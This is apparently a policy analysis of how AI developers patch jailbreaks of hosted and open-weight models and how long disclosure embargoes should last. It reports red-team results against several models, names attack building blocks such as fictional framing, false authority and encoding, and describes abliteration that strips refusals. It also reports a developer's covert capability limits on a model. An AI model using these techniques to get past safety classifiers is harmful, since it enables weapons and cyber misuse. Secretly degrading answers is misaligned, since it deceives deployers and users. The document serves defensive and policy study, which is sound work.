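Suppose the new Fable 5 classifier misses exactly 1 per cent of attempts to use the reported technique, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, by the same formula used for Zerologon.

| Attempts | Blocks 99% | Blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 69 | 50% | 6.7% |
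| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

Both columns are consistent with "over 99 per cent", so the unpublished decimals matter a great deal to anyone estimating the remaining risk.

The formula probably overstates the danger in the Fable 5 case. To begin with, the attempts aren't independent. The missed 1 per cent may consist of a few particular requests that the classifier nearly always allows, in which case someone who keeps repeating a blocked request will get nowhere. (An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula suggests, so this doesn't always favour the defender.)

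Developers can also notice somebody making hundreds of suspicious requests. If a developer closed an account after 20 attempts, an attacker would have an 18 per cent chance of getting past a classifier that blocks 99 per cent of attempts, but could open more accounts. Fable 5's safeguards include a later review of usage for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI looks for repeated attempts when deciding whether to restrict an account.

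Finally, an answer that gets through may not be useful, as Anthropic said of those its new classifier missed. Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one jailbreak and 49 per cent with another.

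Some jailbreaks barely weaken the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6 per cent for the normal model. Developers therefore have to measure how useful a jailbroken model's answers are and can't assume that the jailbreak has weakened it.

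The 99 per cent figure also applies only to one known technique. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult mixture of risky conversations, and the system flagged 94.8 per cent of those about biology and 80.6 per cent of those about cybersecurity. The two companies ran different tests, so the results can't be used to judge whose safeguards are better, but they are some evidence that stopping a known technique is easier than recognising dangerous requests in general.

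### How would anyone know that a fix is complete?

Federal agencies could run a script to check whether a domain controller had the Zerologon update, but testers can check a jailbreak fix only by trying the jailbreak many times and counting the successes. If the classifier blocks all of 300 attempts, they can be fairly confident that its miss rate is below 1 per cent, because a classifier with a 1 per cent miss rate would block all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts.

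Even if a model blocked a jailbreak 3,000 times, a reworded version might still work. As CNAS explains, a machine-learning system learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and more examples improve that boundary but don't make it perfect. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best attack it found, the model solved 10 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. This is good evidence that the stronger safeguards stop that attack, but no test can rule out every other attack.

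Who does the testing also matters, because a developer has an interest in declaring a repair successful. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several of the 2026 repairs.

| Model | Problem | Repair | Outside recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours | OpenAI made several updates | AISI could not verify the final version |
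| Fable 5, June | Amazon got past the cyber safeguards | Anthropic trained a new classifier | CAISI tested it, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figures |
| GPT-5.6, July | AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks | Each later round found more; OpenAI reports no outside check of the last repairs |

In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI gave AISI a misconfigured version, so AISI couldn't tell whether the final safeguards stopped its jailbreak. Other outside testers had also found serious cyber jailbreaks, and OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the ones the company had verified. AISI's jailbreak was more worrying, though, because it had worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

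Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring about Fable 5's defences as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved them, because the researchers also gave that rating to the version Amazon had got past.

AISI could test GPT-5.6 more thoroughly than most attackers because it could see the classifiers' decisions in real time and read the exact wording of the policy they applied. It often developed a jailbreak within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI tried to block each one, but AISI found others when it tested the improved system, and it expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private testing organisations also had access from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before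 publishing its report on 9 July. Developers can evidently fix individual jailbreaks within weeks, but the GPT-5.6 tests give little reason to think that the fixes covered whole classes of jailbreak.

### Can a developer quickly block a whole class?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google about whether fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. The *Rapid Response* experiment is the best direct evidence for their view that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

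Peng and colleagues gave their defences as few as one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used them to retrain a small filter. Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6 per cent, and of altered versions of those attacks by 93.6 per cent. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 12 per cent without the imitations and 1.3 per cent with all 1,000 per example.

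This is a strong result for a defence built from so few examples, but the test was easier than real life in some ways. The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker could search the repaired filter for weaknesses. They also assumed that the developer would notice a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. They measured how many examples the filter needed, but not how many hours a company would take to test and deploy it. They warned that a rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

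In Anthropic's later tests of stronger defences, Cunningham and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in an earlier design that used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Some attacks had got through because neither classifier checked the whole exchange. The new design checks each answer together with the request. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a more computationally demanding one. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38 per cent for the original classifiers.

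Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to get weapons-related information past it. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack answered all eight. An intermediate version had yielded five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. The final version appears better, but one discovery is very little evidence. If it had been no better, testers would have expected to find about 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none nearly half the time.

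Results for the intermediate version also depended heavily on who tested it. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper came out, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The six-hour success against GPT-5.5 followed in April. According to CNAS, Anthropic's own report on Fable 5 says AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. These tests covered different models and subjects, so they don't show that any one fix became less effective, only that a good result in January didn't guarantee protection against the methods available by spring.

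Stronger defences still make attackers work harder. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that AISI had broken every leading model it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards and found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle for a casual user, but not for a determined and well-funded group.

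Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore make the stronger case about the immediate repair. A company can often block a reported technique and many similar ones within weeks, so the need for long-term research is a weak reason to turn reports away. Google's view is more convincing about the larger problem. One of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. At that rate, blocking jailbreaks one at a time would never end, and even a method that blocks a whole class at a time would need constant updating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that developers set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding, which makes it hard to know how often quick repairs happen.

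### Does patching mean retraining?

Developers can usually patch a model that they run on their own servers without retraining it. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier and reported no change to the main model. The classifier is also an AI model that Anthropic had to train, but replacing a small filter takes much less work than retraining the model it protects, and is less likely to change how that model behaves elsewhere.

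Retraining matters more when the developer needs the model itself to behave differently, because filters can fail and some copies of a model may run without them. But retraining may not fix the problem quickly. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows for cases that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to fix. The developer would have to restrict access, withdraw the model or accept the risk while it worked on a better fix.

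## Who remains exposed after an AI developer has fixed a flaw?

Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier ran alongside the model, so every customer who returned to Anthropic's own service on 1 July 2026 got it at once without installing anything. Samba could never deliver fixes this way, and some makers of storage devices took months to pass on its SambaCry fix.

People also use models through cloud platforms, products built on older versions, and downloaded copies. In each case, a different party has to act before a fix takes effect.

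| Route | Who must act | Likely delay | Can anyone refuse or remove the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | None once the fix is live | No, short of leaving the service |
| A cloud platform that resells the model | The developer, and sometimes the platform | Probably days | The platform might delay it, but its customers can't |
| An older version or a fine-tuned copy | The deployer, if the fix is in the model itself | Days to months | The deployer can put it off while the old version is available |
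| A downloaded open-weight model | Everyone who holds a copy | Days to never | Yes, both |

The delays are rough estimates, based on a few cases and on how each route works.

### Cloud platforms

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry resell Claude. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and developer platform first, promising to re-enable it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible", and access there followed soon afterwards. The delay exposed nobody because Fable 5 had been offline everywhere since 12 June. If Anthropic had kept the model running during the repair, a similar delay could have left the clouds' customers using the old classifier.

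The length of such a lag depends on who operates the safeguards. A platform that forwards requests to the developer gets the fix as soon as the developer deploys it, while one that runs the model and its filters on its own machines may have to install and test the update first. In both cases the developer knows which few companies to contact, so its position is much easier than the Samba Team's.

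### Staying on an older version

A deployer that has tested its product with one version of a model may not want the next one. It can *pin* the version, so that its product keeps requesting the old model after a newer one comes out. Developers allow this by keeping several models in service. Anthropic, for example, still offered Opus 4.8 after it launched Fable 5.

A deployer who pins an older version of a model may still get a fix. If the fix is a filter that works with any model, the developer can put it in front of the old version too. But OpenAI has to train some of its classifiers separately for each model, so an older version could get its update later or not at all. A fix made by retraining exists only in the new version, so the deployer has to switch to get it.

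In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of SpaceXAI's Grok. An expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3 but not on Grok 4.5. Anyone who had pinned Grok 4.3 would have kept a weakness that Grok 4.5 seemed not to have. Upgrading would not have helped in the other four areas tested, where Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

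*Fine-tuning* makes it harder to switch to a repaired model. A deployer fine-tunes a model by training it further on examples of the deployer's own, such as past conversations with customers, which changes the model's parameters. If the developer later retrains the original model, the deployer's copy does not change. To get the fix, the deployer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model and test the result.

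### How many American companies run downloaded models?

Nobody knows who remains exposed, and the lack of a count makes it harder to get fixes installed. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) spent seven months investigating how US businesses use Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the committees' report, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times or try it once and abandon it. But the three companies the committees examined were using these models for substantial work.

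Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

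This is convenient for Airbnb and DoorDash, but it means Alibaba has no contract or invoice showing who is running Qwen. If Alibaba learned of a serious flaw, it could publish a warning and hope that the right people read it. CISA, by contrast, could give each federal agency a deadline for fixing Zerologon and ask each one by name for a report.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Until then, a Cursor customer who read about a flaw in Moonshot's model had no reason to think it mattered to them. People who owned a storage device in 2017 had the same difficulty with Samba, but their devices still ran Samba's own code. Anysphere had trained Moonshot's model further, so a jailbreak of the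 original might not work on Composer 2, and somebody would have to test it.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations from the committees' two chairmen, including an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. The chairmen, both Republicans, are mainly worried about dependence on China, and they also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. But the case for a bill of materials also applies to American open-weight models, because a company that had downloaded one would be just as hard to find and warn.

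DoorDash told the committees that it could need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch most of its other uses to another model almost immediately. The chairmen's comparison with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove, therefore seems too pessimistic for most of the uses DoorDash described. A deployer may not need to replace the model, because it can put its own safety classifier in front of the model instead. But it would have to build or buy that classifier, and a small company may not have anyone who can do so.

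### Can a developer fix a model that people have already downloaded?

An open-weight developer has the most control before release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before releasing the weights. If they had found a flaw, Z.ai could have corrected it in every future copy. The company then released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and share it.

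Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can publish a repaired version, warn users and ask hosting sites to take down the old files, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have. Z.ai may also filter requests on its own service, but those filters don't come with the download. For this reason, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) cautioned that its results, which came from downloaded weights, might not match the behaviour of Z.ai's service.

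There is little public evidence of what open-weight developers do after someone reports a flaw. The closest evidence comes from two tests of successive Z.ai models. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working exploits. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then reported that simple techniques got past the new model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

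Z.ai evidently had not built strong safeguards after CAISI's findings. It may not have had time, since much of the work on GLM-5.3 was probably over by July. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their test differed from CAISI's, so the two results don't show whether GLM-5.3 was better or worse than its predecessor.

Even a good repair might not last. The House committees described a modification of Z.ai's newest open-weight model that cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, for an estimated $4,400. CAISI mentions one such method, *abliteration*, which alters a model to stop it refusing requests. Anyone who can modify the current version in this way can presumably do the same to a repaired one.

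An unpatched model also differs from an unpatched file server in who gets hurt. The owner of a storage device vulnerable to SambaCry was the likely victim, and so had good reason to install the fix once they heard about it. Someone who wants a model to write ransomware has good reason to keep the flawed copy, and the victims cannot make them replace it. Fixes for open-weight models therefore mainly help deployers like Airbnb, which would not want a guest to jailbreak its assistant, and do very little to stop people who download a model to misuse it.

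### The same attacks on four developers' models

An attacker doesn't need a downloaded copy if another company's hosted model will give the same help. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four developers' main models to test how much hosted models differ.

Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. A building block might be a fictional setting for the request, a false claim of authority or a way of encoding the text. The blocks could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester assemble another 500 by hand.

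They then wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they tested the attacks in three rounds:

1. Every attack faced eight requests in each area. It stayed in the running for an area if it worked on at least four of them.
2. The remaining attacks faced 24 different requests in that area and had to succeed on at least half.
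3. Those that were left faced all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent, or 54 requests.

Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail. The results differed enormously:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
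|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and almost half did against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

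*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, states that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had closed were therefore still open at Google and SpaceXAI. The test did not follow any one jailbreak from a report at one company to a fix at another, so it can't show whether Google and SpaceXAI hadn't heard of these attacks or had given them less priority. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version before publication, so they now know about these attacks.

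FAR.AI's summary calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That may be fair to companies as large as Google, but strong safeguards take time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest ones to more than a year of work on layered defences. Samba could add Microsoft's check for suspicious Netlogon challenges within days of the flaw becoming public, but an AI developer that learns how a competitor blocks a class of jailbreak still has to build and train its own version.

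The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't rule out a large number of working attacks. If 0.3 per cent of combinations worked on a model, or 300,000 out of 100 million, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which tend to work better against strong defences. AISI had already broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards repeatedly.

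A fix at a single developer can still help despite this comparison. An attacker who switches from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 gets only what Grok 4.5 can do, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help. If the best-protected model is also the most capable, its safeguards still limit what the attacker can do. They make very little difference if the weaker model can do the job as well, as Opus 4.8 could with the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

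### When a fix changes somebody else's product

When deployers can't refuse a fix, it also reaches those who would have preferred not to have it. After Anthropic's July update, a company selling a coding assistant built on Fable 5 might have found more of its customers' harmless requests going to Opus 4.8, even though it hadn't changed its product.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it included hidden limits that made some answers less useful. It gave up the secrecy within days, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). From then on, the service told deployers' software when it had refused a request and why. Deployers can record and count those messages, but they can't tell a hidden limit from a model that is bad at the task.

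Days after Fable 5 came back in July, some users complained that it had got worse. With the messages, a deployer could count how many of its requests were going to Opus 4.8, but it would still have had to read them to find out how many Anthropic had blocked by mistake.

Between June and August, Anthropic changed how Fable 5's safeguards behaved at least three times, by making refusals visible, replacing the cyber classifier and refining the biology classifier. The model's name stayed the same, so deployers could not tell from it that the safeguards had changed. Pinning a version by name may therefore keep the parameters the same while the filters around them change. A separate version number for the safeguards would let a deployer match a sudden rise in complaints to a particular update.

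Deployers can run *regression tests*, which repeat a fixed set of typical requests after each change to check that nothing has stopped working. These tests miss small changes unless the set is large. If a new classifier raised the rate of false alarms from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, a deployer that tested 100 harmless requests would still have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). On a service with as many exchanges as Airbnb's assistant, the same increase would block 320 more harmless requests a day.

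The developer can measure this better because it sees far more traffic. Before a new classifier starts blocking requests, the developer could run it for a week without blocking anything and tell each deployer which requests it would have blocked, much as Microsoft logged insecure Netlogon devices before shutting them out. The deployer could then rewrite its standing instructions, ask for an exemption or arrange for another model to take over. Publishing the false alarm rate for common tasks such as debugging would also help, and the main drawback for the developer would be some embarrassment.

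A week's trial is reasonable for a routine update, but too long if attackers are already using the jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms how serious they are. Deployers can't expect much warning in those cases. Advance notice to thousands of them would probably leak, and attackers would then know that a working jailbreak existed and that they had a few days left to use it.

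## How long should the details of a jailbreak stay secret?

Until a developer has blocked a jailbreak, anyone who learns the exact prompt can use it. Software vendors face the same danger with an unpatched flaw and use embargoes to limit it. An embargo's length depends mostly on what people have to do before it ends.

### How software embargoes get their length

Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the technical details even if there is no fix. For more than a decade before that, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that people can install it. A vendor that has nearly finished can get a 14-day extension, but the deadline drops to seven days if attackers are already using the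 flaw.

The threat of publication seems to work. By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them, or 4.5 per cent, without a patch. Some repairs need longer than 90 days. Badlock took 256 days to patch, so under this rule its details would have come out more than five months before the patches. Project Zero has made ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

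Linux distributors work to a much shorter limit. They share a private mailing list, for which Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. Openwall asks finders to consider telling the program's developers first, so a fix may already exist when the distributors hear of the flaw. In that case, the 14 days only have to cover packaging and testing. When the embargo ends, the finder must publish enough detail for distributors outside the list to fix the flaw.

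The Linux kernel developers start counting even later. Their *Security bugs* document allows a delay of seven days once a fix is ready, or 14 in exceptional cases.

AI is now shortening the longer disclosure deadlines. Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in other organisations' software, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with a much shorter one from January 2027.

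| Policy | Clock starts | Normal limit | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days | 14 days |
| Linux distributors' list | Message to the list | 14 days | None |
| Linux kernel team | Fix ready | 7 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | Report to the vendor | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 14 days |

Ninety days seems longer than a developer needs to fix a jailbreak of a hosted model. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service with a new classifier after 19 days. A fix that required retraining could take longer, but a developer can often add a temporary filter in the meantime.

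### Should anyone announce that a report exists?

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing its reports before vendors had fixed the flaws. Willis (2025) explained that the team would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and give the dates of the report and the deadline, but would publish nothing about how the flaw works. For example, one entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows only that Apple received a report about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026 and has until 28 January 2027.

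The policy is mainly for companies that build products from other people's code. Willis calls the delay before they adopt a fix the "upstream patch gap", and the response to SambaCry is a good example. If the makers of storage devices had known in early May 2017 that a Samba fix was coming, they could have worked out in advance which of their products contained Samba. Many were still working this out a week after the fix came out.

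This partly answers the critics of Badlock's early announcement, who thought that naming Windows and Samba together had narrowed attackers' search. A notice about one large Apple product narrows the search far less, though a notice about a small component would reveal more. Apple's notices also appear in a routine list, without a logo.

Dan Kaminsky's objection to Badlock still applies to most users, who can't do anything until there is a patch. Willis accepts that the policy may bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors whose code nobody else builds on. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomes the pressure on vendors but raises the concern that notices that don't indicate severity could cause needless panic.

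An AI developer could publish a similar notice, stating that it had received a report of a universal jailbreak in a named model on 3 March and would say more by 2 April. Attackers would learn little, since testers have found jailbreaks in every leading model they have tried. Deployers could ask whether the versions they use have the same weakness, and outsiders could track how long the developer was taking. But if the jailbreak were already circulating, the people using it could work out from the date roughly how long they had left.

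### What to publish, and when

A jailbreak report contains several kinds of information, which can be published at different times. The timings below are suggestions, not any organisation's policy.

| Information | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Outsiders can track the developer's response | Very little | Within about a week |
| Which models have it | Deployers can add checks or switch models | A list of targets | Once every affected developer has the report |
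| The general class | Other developers and researchers can test for it | A direction to search in | After the main developers have a fix |
| The exact prompt | Outsiders can check the fix | An attack they can copy | Some weeks after the fix, if simple variants also fail |
| The harmful output | Specialists can judge how serious it is | The forbidden help itself | Never, for weapons instructions |

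Publishing a jailbreak's exact prompt calls for more caution than publishing the technical details of a typical software flaw. Project Zero argues that its reports rarely help attackers, because turning one into a practical attack takes a lot of further work, and anyone skilled enough to do that work could usually find another flaw anyway. A jailbreak prompt may need no further work, since someone who doesn't understand why it works can still paste it into a chat window.

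Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks has four components, one of which is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score on this component, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic's example of a jailbreak in the top band is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore move it into a higher band even though the model hasn't changed.

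Fixing the model doesn't make a jailbreak's harmful output safe. A software exploit stops working on a machine once its owner installs the patch, but accurate instructions for a chemical weapon remain just as dangerous after every developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. If a cyber jailbreak's output describes an unknown flaw in a company's software, the finder should also report that flaw to the company.

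Developers need more detail about a jailbreak than the public does. Peng and colleagues used actual examples to train filters to block whole classes of jailbreak, so a private report that described only the class would be much less useful. A sensible embargo would keep the prompt from the public but share it with the developers who have to write the fix.

### Does publication help defenders less in AI?

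In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared misuse. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Other researchers used ideas from software security to argue for publishing such models promptly, because attackers could build their own and defenders needed something to study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that lessons from software might not apply to AI.

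Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers if they can use the information and would not have obtained it anyway. It is most useful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders if an effective defence exists and they can put it in place without too much expense or effort.

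Software flaws do well by this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and customers can install it easily. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. But misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

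Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research, however, not about jailbreaks of commercial services. Unlike the developer of a file server, the developer of a hosted model can impose a fix centrally, which Shevlane and Dafoe count in favour of publication. But the fix is less likely to be complete than a file server patch, because a reworded prompt may still get through. Details of a blocked jailbreak could therefore help someone write the next one.

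Central fixes also remove one of the main reasons for publishing. Software vendors issue advisories partly to get customers to install the patch, but Fable 5's users received the new classifier without needing to know about the jailbreak. Publishing something can still warn other developers and let outsiders judge the response. But developers can exchange prompts privately, and a developer can publish its response time without the prompt. Shevlane and Dafoe's caution therefore still makes sense for the exact prompt, even though their argument about the difficulty of spreading fixes mostly doesn't apply to hosted models.

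If an embargo on a jailbreak of an open-weight model lasted until everyone had fixed their copy, it would never end. Master-keyed locks posed a similar problem in 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Secrecy would also do little to stop determined attackers, who can modify their own copy of the model so that it rarely refuses anything. It would protect deployers who run the model in their products, so giving them a fixed period to add a filter makes more sense than waiting for every copy to change.

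### How soon will someone else find it?

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Suppose other people independently discover a flaw at a constant average rate of λ per day. In a short interval Δt, the chance that nobody finds it is about 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these chances over T days gives e^(−λT), so the chance that at least one other person finds it in that time is 1 − e^(−λT). This is the continuous version of the formula used for repeated Zerologon attempts.

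The rates below are invented to show how much the result depends on λ.

| Invented rate | Chance within 14 days | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery per 1,000 days (λ = 0.001) | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| One discovery per 100 days (λ = 0.01) | 13% | 59% |
| One discovery per 10 days (λ = 0.1) | 75% | 99.99% |

At the lowest rate, a vendor can take 90 days without much risk of rediscovery. At the highest, somebody else will probably find the flaw within two weeks, so even a rough temporary defence is better than a careful repair three months later. None of these rates justifies publishing the details before there is a fix, because a 13 per cent chance that one more person knows the method is much less dangerous than everyone knowing it.

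*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 software flaws, mostly serious ones, and found independent duplicate reports for 340, or 12.7 per cent.

| Software | Flaws examined | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

These figures are probably too low. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it, and researchers have little reason to report one that already has a patch. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them.

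The data also don't fit a constant rate. For Chrome, 6.9 per cent of the flaws had a second report within a month. At that rate, about 58 per cent would have had one within a year, but only 10.2 per cent did. This is presumably partly because reports stop once a patch is out. Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find, so several people may find an easy one almost at once while a hard one stays hidden for years. Anyone who finds a flaw easily should therefore assume that λ is high.

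No comparable rate seems to exist for jailbreaks, and it would be hard to define one because two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness. The rate would also be only part of the answer, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that works, not just the one under embargo. FAR.AI's expert found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so keeping one of them secret would have made little difference. The same expert found none for Fable 5, so a single working prompt for that model would be much more valuable and more worth keeping secret.

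### Do embargoes still work when AI finds the flaws?

Rediscovery has become a pressing problem for open-source maintainers. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, April 2026) describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo.

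Several maintainers agreed. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during the embargo. Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer quoted by Allard (2026), said embargoes "now play against security" because users remain exposed while developers wait.

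Private handling also caused practical problems. In a later message, Stanley said that the volume of reports was leading to more accidental leaks, and that overworked developers were using public AI services to write fixes for secret flaws. Publishing a report immediately would let many more people help fix the flaw.

There were also good arguments for keeping embargoes. Colleagues told Stanley that new information took about six months to get into public models, much longer than OpenStack's 90-day maximum embargo. Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everybody patches at the same time. Publishing reports early can also discourage people from reporting bugs. ROI AI (2026), which had sent OpenStack a dozen reports, said it would not have reported one serious bug if it had known the project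 would make it public.

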